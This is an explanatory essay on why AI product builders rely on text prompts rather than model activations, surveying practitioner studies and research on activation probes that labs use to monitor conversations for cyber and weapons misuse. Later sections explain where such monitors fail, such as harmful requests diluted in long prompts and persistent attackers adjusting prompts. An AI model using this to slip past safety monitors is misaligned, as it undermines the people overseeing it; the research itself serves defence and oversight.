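After word2vec came out in 2013, a builder who wanted to sort restaurant reviews into good and bad would download a file of word vectors, look up the words in each review, and train a small classifier on their vectors. In 2018, ELMo replaced the file with a model that the builder ran on each review. The model's activations became the classifier's input, and training determined how much to take from each layer. All these builders had to handle vectors, though few asked what a particular direction meant.

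With BERT, released later in 2018, builders added a small output layer and then trained the whole model on their labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. They no longer worked with the activations directly. Each task also got its own copy of the weights, which takes up about 0.7 gigabytes for the larger version of BERT (340 million parameters at two bytes each). GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, so a copy would take up 350 gigabytes. OpenAI didn't release the weights anyway, and instead offered access through an interface that took text and returned text.

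*Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of the methods that followed, describes the change formally. Earlier systems learned P(y | x), the probability of a label *y* given an input *x*. With prompting, the builder puts *x* into a template with a gap, which the language model fills. The review "The soup was cold" might become "The soup was cold. Overall, the meal was ___", and the builder compares the probabilities of "good" and "bad". The survey attributes the method's appeal to how little labelled data it needs. The model has already learned from huge amounts of raw text, so a new task requires a new template and few or no examples.

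Builders stopped working directly with vectors because they no longer had to train anything, so their move to text is not evidence against vectors as a way to control a model.

### What builders do now

The most detailed evidence on current practice comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and collected 306 survey responses from people who build them. They based their main results on the interviews and the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in pilot. All survey questions were optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

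| Practice | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model from a commercial provider | 17 of 20 | Interviews |
| Existing model without further training | 14 of 20 | Interviews |
| Fine-tuning on examples, always or for some clients | 5 of 20 | Interviews |
| Model trained with reinforcement learning | 1 of 20 | Interviews |
| Prompts written by hand | 34% of 53 | Survey |
| Prompts written by hand with a language model's help | 45% of 53 | Survey |
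| Software that optimises prompts automatically | 9% of 53 | Survey |

Four of the five teams that fine-tuned a model used unmodified ones alongside it. Nine of the 20 teams had built retrieval into their workflows, either as a tool the agent calls or as a fixed step, and 69% of the surveyed systems retrieve confidential data. About half of the surveyed systems have prompts under 500 tokens, though a few use more than 10,000.

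Pan and colleagues give no figure for the use of probes, steering vectors or other methods that work with activations. The earlier industry surveys they review don't either, since they cover motives, business value and organisational readiness. We can therefore only infer that builders rarely use activations from what they report doing instead, though this inference is fairly safe for the 17 teams using closed models. The sample also over-represents the researchers' own networks and people who attend events about agents, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the shares as estimates for the whole industry.

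### Interfaces that return only text

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their main models through interfaces that return text, in some cases with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Builders who use these interfaces don't receive the models' activations, so they can't fit probes to them.

Sending the vectors would also be cumbersome. An activation with 5,120 entries takes up about 10 kilobytes at two bytes per entry, while its token is only about four characters long. For a conversation of 19,000 tokens, the text takes up about 76 kilobytes, while the activations from a single layer take up 195 megabytes. Size is a weak reason for providing nothing, though, because a provider could run the probe itself and return one number per token.

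Open-weight models have no such restriction. Anyone who runs one can save every activation, so if access were the only obstacle, builders with open models should be using activations often. Three of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used open models, either because closed models cost too much at high volume or because regulations kept them from sending data to a provider. The study doesn't mention any team that picked an open model to look inside it. One of the three, which uses its model to maintain infrastructure, used its access to the weights to fine-tune them.

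Three teams are too few to prove much, but the other teams also chose their models. They tried the strongest ones they could get and kept the one that performed best on their task. Apparently none of them thought activations were worth losing some performance. Some may never have considered the trade-off, which would also need explaining.

### Prompting may be good enough

Two of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed said existing models already met their needs without further training. The steering experiments also support working through text, since a good prompt matched or beat most steering vectors, usually with fewer side effects.

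Builders still want better performance. In the survey, 38% named core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top priority in development, far more than named compliance or governance. Prompting works well enough for their products because they design them to allow for its failures, giving agents little freedom. About two-thirds of the surveyed systems take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Among systems whose builders answered the question on evaluation, 74% rely on people to check the output.

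Pan and colleagues found three recurring problems in the interviews: teams lacked test cases, errors increased with the complexity of the task, and old software was hard to connect. A steering vector doesn't help with the first or the third. It might reduce some errors, and a reviewer could use a probe that detects invented facts to decide which answers to read closely. But a team without test cases would also have trouble finding out whether the probe worked.

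### A new model needs new vectors

A probe works only with the model it was built for. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its own language model, Beam. Its input is 5,120 numbers from one layer. A model whose activations have 4,096 entries would give it the wrong number of inputs, and a different model with 5,120 would arrange its information along different directions. Steering vectors are limited to one model for the same reasons.

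Builders worry about work that depends on a particular model. Several teams told Pan and colleagues that fine-tuning is hard to maintain because they have to repeat it, at considerable cost, whenever the underlying model changes. The same concern would discourage them from using vectors.

Prompts don't transfer cleanly between models either. Teams reported that their prompts, tests and surrounding software had become tied to the behaviour of one model, and that a newer model could break a working product. Some kept the old model running alongside the new one for this reason. But an old prompt will at least run on a new model and may need only a few changes, whereas an old vector is useless with a new model.

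Refitting may also take less work than it seems, because the labelled text, which takes the most work to produce, can be reused. Alfano and colleagues obtained their activations by running recorded conversations, including some written by other models, through Beam. For a new model, they could run the same 2.1 billion tokens of training text through it and fit a new probe of about 350,000 parameters. A builder with a few thousand examples would have far less to do. Checking that the new probe works as well as the old one is harder.

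This explanation is also weakest for open-weight models, which give builders the most access. An open-weight model stays the same for as long as the builder keeps the file, while a closed model may become unavailable when its provider retires it.

### Missing software and missing skills

Researchers have good tools for working with a model's internal representations. nnsight is a Python library for reading and changing activations while an open-weight model runs, and Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up such models' features and test the effect of changing them. But a product has to answer many users at once, so builders use serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang.

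A serving engine saves time by processing tokens from many users together. The activations in one pass might include the 300th token of one conversation and the 12th of another, and the mixture changes from one pass to the next. Software that runs a probe therefore has to track which row of numbers belongs to which user. Khatri (2026) writes in *Undercurrent* that existing tools for reading activations were made for offline research and don't run inside these engines. *Undercurrent* is an open-source library meant to fill this gap, so Khatri has an interest in showing that the gap exists.

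The library keeps track of the rows and lets a builder specify in a settings file which layers and positions to read. The builder also has to make choices that don't come up in a research notebook. A probe can run in the main process, where it can stop an answer before the next token, or alongside it, where it doesn't delay the answer but may flag a problem too late. If a probe takes too long, the software can either let the request go ahead unchecked or block it.

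Collecting activations from larger models takes more work, and few builders would attempt it at the largest scale for a side project. *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools and services, built a system that collected 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open-weight model.

A lack of software was probably an obstacle until recently, but it is becoming a smaller one. Khatri published *Undercurrent* in November 2026, and Alfano and colleagues released instructions that month for running their probe in vLLM and SGLang. If missing software was the main reason builders worked through text, more of those with open models should start using probes over the next year or two.

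There is little evidence on whether builders have the skills to use probes. Seventeen of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had written their own agent software rather than use a ready-made framework, so they were clearly capable engineers. But fitting and testing a probe takes different knowledge, and the study doesn't report whether the teams had it.

### Text that people can read and review

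In the interviews, builders said that they prefer methods they can control and interpret, and that let them make changes quickly. Many of their products serve fields such as insurance and human resources, where the people who know what a good answer looks like don't work with machine learning. Because a prompt is a text document, a nurse or a lawyer can object to a sentence in it, and a colleague can see what changed between two versions. A steering vector for politeness is a list of several thousand numbers, and a reviewer learns nothing from comparing two such lists by eye.

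However, builders can read a prompt without knowing what it does. Nobody can tell from reading 10,000 tokens of instructions which ones the model will follow in a given case. Builders have to run the model to find out, as they would with a vector. A vector can also come with a label, the examples it was made from and a set of test results. Tools that translate activations into sentences further reduce the difference between vectors and text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released such tools for several popular open models, though the descriptions contain invented details.

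Automatic prompt optimisers try many wordings and keep the ones that score best. They work with closed models, need no special serving software, and produce text that anyone can read. Yet only 9% of the surveyed systems use them, and only one of the 20 interviewed teams had tried one. Pan and colleagues suspect that such optimisation creates extra engineering work. Since builders also pass over a method that has none of the drawbacks particular to vectors, part of their reluctance to use vectors must be a general preference for simple methods. An optimiser also needs a set of scored examples, which three-quarters of the interviewed teams didn't have, and a probe likewise needs labelled examples.

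### Companies that use probes to detect misuse

The main exceptions are companies that check their models' conversations for dangerous requests. A probe can do this at almost no extra cost because it uses activations the model has already computed. The more obvious method, having a second language model read everything, is expensive. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's text classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

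Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, work out the difference for Google's Gemma 3 models. A linear probe on all 46 layers of the 27-billion-parameter model, with 4,096 entries per activation as they count it, needs one multiplication and one addition for each entry:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many as the probes. On a fixed set of known jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the probes were about as hard to get past as Anthropic's fine-tuned classifiers. The probes did worse with access to fewer layers.

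An earlier post from Anthropic reported the more modest result that a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model. It also suggested using the probe as a first filter, with a larger classifier to check whatever the probe flags.

Google DeepMind has put probes into the version of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) developed them to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because such requests look much like ordinary questions about computer security. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones.

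A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the probe gives each token a score, averages the scores and flags the prompt if the average is above zero. Ten consecutive tokens of a harmful request score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 40 tokens, the average is (50 − 30) / 40 = 0.5, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is (50 − 9,990) / 10,000 = −0.99, so the probe misses the same request. If the probe instead averages over every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest result, it gets 5 for both prompts. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe works on this principle, with learned weights inside each stretch. They chose a design that works on prompts of different lengths because training on long prompts raised costs more than tenfold.

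They then combined the probe with a language model, using two thresholds. The system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and otherwise sends it to the language model. The probe alone made slightly fewer errors than the language models they compared it with, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending 8% of prompts on to Gemini 2.5 Flash led to fewer errors than either made alone, though the margins of error are wide. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026*, both Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use such combinations.

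Kramár and colleagues are frank about one failure. Their methods did little to stop attackers who keep adjusting a prompt until it works.

### A closer look at one probe

Alfano and colleagues report their results in enough detail to show where a probe helps. Their probe reads one layer of Beam at every token and reduces that layer's 5,120 entries to 64. It then updates a small running memory, so each score also reflects earlier parts of the conversation.

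The aim was to detect harmful conversations and locate the harmful part. For training, a language model split 52,000 conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled over a million chunks as harmful or harmless. A probe trained on these labels scored 0.90 at picking out harmful requests, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same kind of probe trained on labels for whole conversations scored only 0.64.

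The comparison below is with Kimi K3, a large general-purpose model that read the text and rated how harmful it was. Alfano and colleagues set both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate validation set.

| Test | Probe (%) | Kimi K3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1 | 72.7 |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1 | 92.6 |
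| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Single harmful requests caught | 78.7 | 75.5 |
| Single harmless security requests flagged | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56 | 0.03 |

The probe leads by 20 points on harmful chunks but by only 1.5 points on whole conversations, so it is much better at locating harm but only slightly better at detecting that a conversation contains any. Kimi K3 raises fewer false alarms on single requests and ordinary coding sessions, although it classified each coding session as a whole while the probe checked every token.

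The probe's lead also can't be attributed to activations alone, because the probe had learned from a million labelled chunks of the same kind as the test, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt at each chunk. A text classifier trained on the same labels might close much of the gap, though it would take more compute to run. The labels also came from a language model. When the researchers read some of the supposed false alarms in harmful conversations, many looked like real harm that the labelling model had missed.

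The timing of the alarms matters if the system is supposed to intervene. Of 2,828 harmful conversations, 279 had their first alarm before the first harmful chunk, 1,586 had it within that chunk, and 795 had it in a later chunk. The remaining 168 had no alarm.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The probe reduced the estimated share of attempts that would have succeeded unnoticed from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker couldn't adapt to the probe, so the result doesn't contradict Google's experience with persistent attackers.

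Running the probe adds a small overhead that depends on the setup. Beam ran on four GPUs. When the probe shared one of them, the system produced 4.8% less text with 64 simultaneous users, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had a fifth GPU to itself, total output fell by only 0.6%, but output per GPU was about 20% lower because of the added GPU.

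### Why labs use probes and builders mostly don't

Google, Anthropic and Reflection AI run their own models, so they have the access they need. They have to check every conversation for the same few dangers, and they can afford to collect many labelled examples. Saving a fraction of the computation on every token is worth a lot to a company that serves millions of people.

Most of the builders in Pan and colleagues' study have less need for cheap, immediate monitoring. Teams said that the cost of running a model was negligible next to the pay of the doctors or engineers whose time it saved, and two-thirds of the surveyed systems can take minutes or longer to answer. A team in that position can have a second model, or a person, read the output. Even among the four interviewed teams with strict time limits, three had fine-tuned their models and the fourth relied on techniques such as caching.

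It also matters that these companies use activations to read a property rather than to change the model's behaviour. A probe saves them from running a second model to read the conversation, so it can be worth using even if it is slightly less accurate. The alternative to a steering vector is a sentence in the prompt, which is easy to write and takes little compute, so the vector is only worth the trouble if it produces better behaviour.

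At least one builder outside the AI labs uses a model's activations in practice. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, notes on a podcast with Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of Goodfire, describes a system at Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, that detects personal data token by token so that the company doesn't pass private details to other providers. The team could not train on real customers' data, so it relied on invented examples that carry over to real messages in both English and Japanese. The account comes from the supplier, and the summary gives no accuracy figures, but the task fits the pattern because the system makes the same fixed check on every token, and sending the text to an outside model would expose the data it is meant to protect.

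### Should an interface hide the activations?

Software engineers have a reasonable argument for building on text rather than activations. David Parnas argued in 1972 that each part of a program should hide the design decisions most likely to change, so that changing one part doesn't break the others. The arrangement of activations changes with every new model. If builders' products depended on it, each upgrade would break them, and providers would face pressure to keep old models running. Because all the models read and write text, a builder can try a competitor's model in an afternoon.

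The text interface protects builders from changes in a model's internal numbers but not from changes in its behaviour, so it hides less than this argument assumes. The teams in Pan and colleagues' study used only text, yet upgrades still broke their products because the teams had come to depend on how one model reacted to their wording.

Builders who don't look inside the model probably give up little control over style and content, given how well prompting did against steering. They may lose more when something goes wrong for reasons that don't appear in the text, as when a Claude model answered English prompts in Russian. Reading the activations helped Anthropic trace that fault to the model's training data, which it could then correct. A builder with the same problem would have added "Answer in English" to the prompt or reported it to Anthropic. Much of what activations reveal is therefore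 useful mainly to whoever trains the model.

The loss is easiest to demonstrate in monitoring. A builder who wants to catch invented facts or leaked personal data as the model writes has to pay for a second model, although the provider could get a similar signal by running a probe on activations it has already computed. The provider could return a score for each token without exposing the activations, and it could refit the probe when it changed models without the builder having to know.

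Every builder wants to detect something different, but each probe so far detects only what its makers chose in advance. Alfano and colleagues want to develop probes that users can instruct in words when the model runs. A builder could then get information from the activations by writing a prompt instead of training a new probe for each policy.
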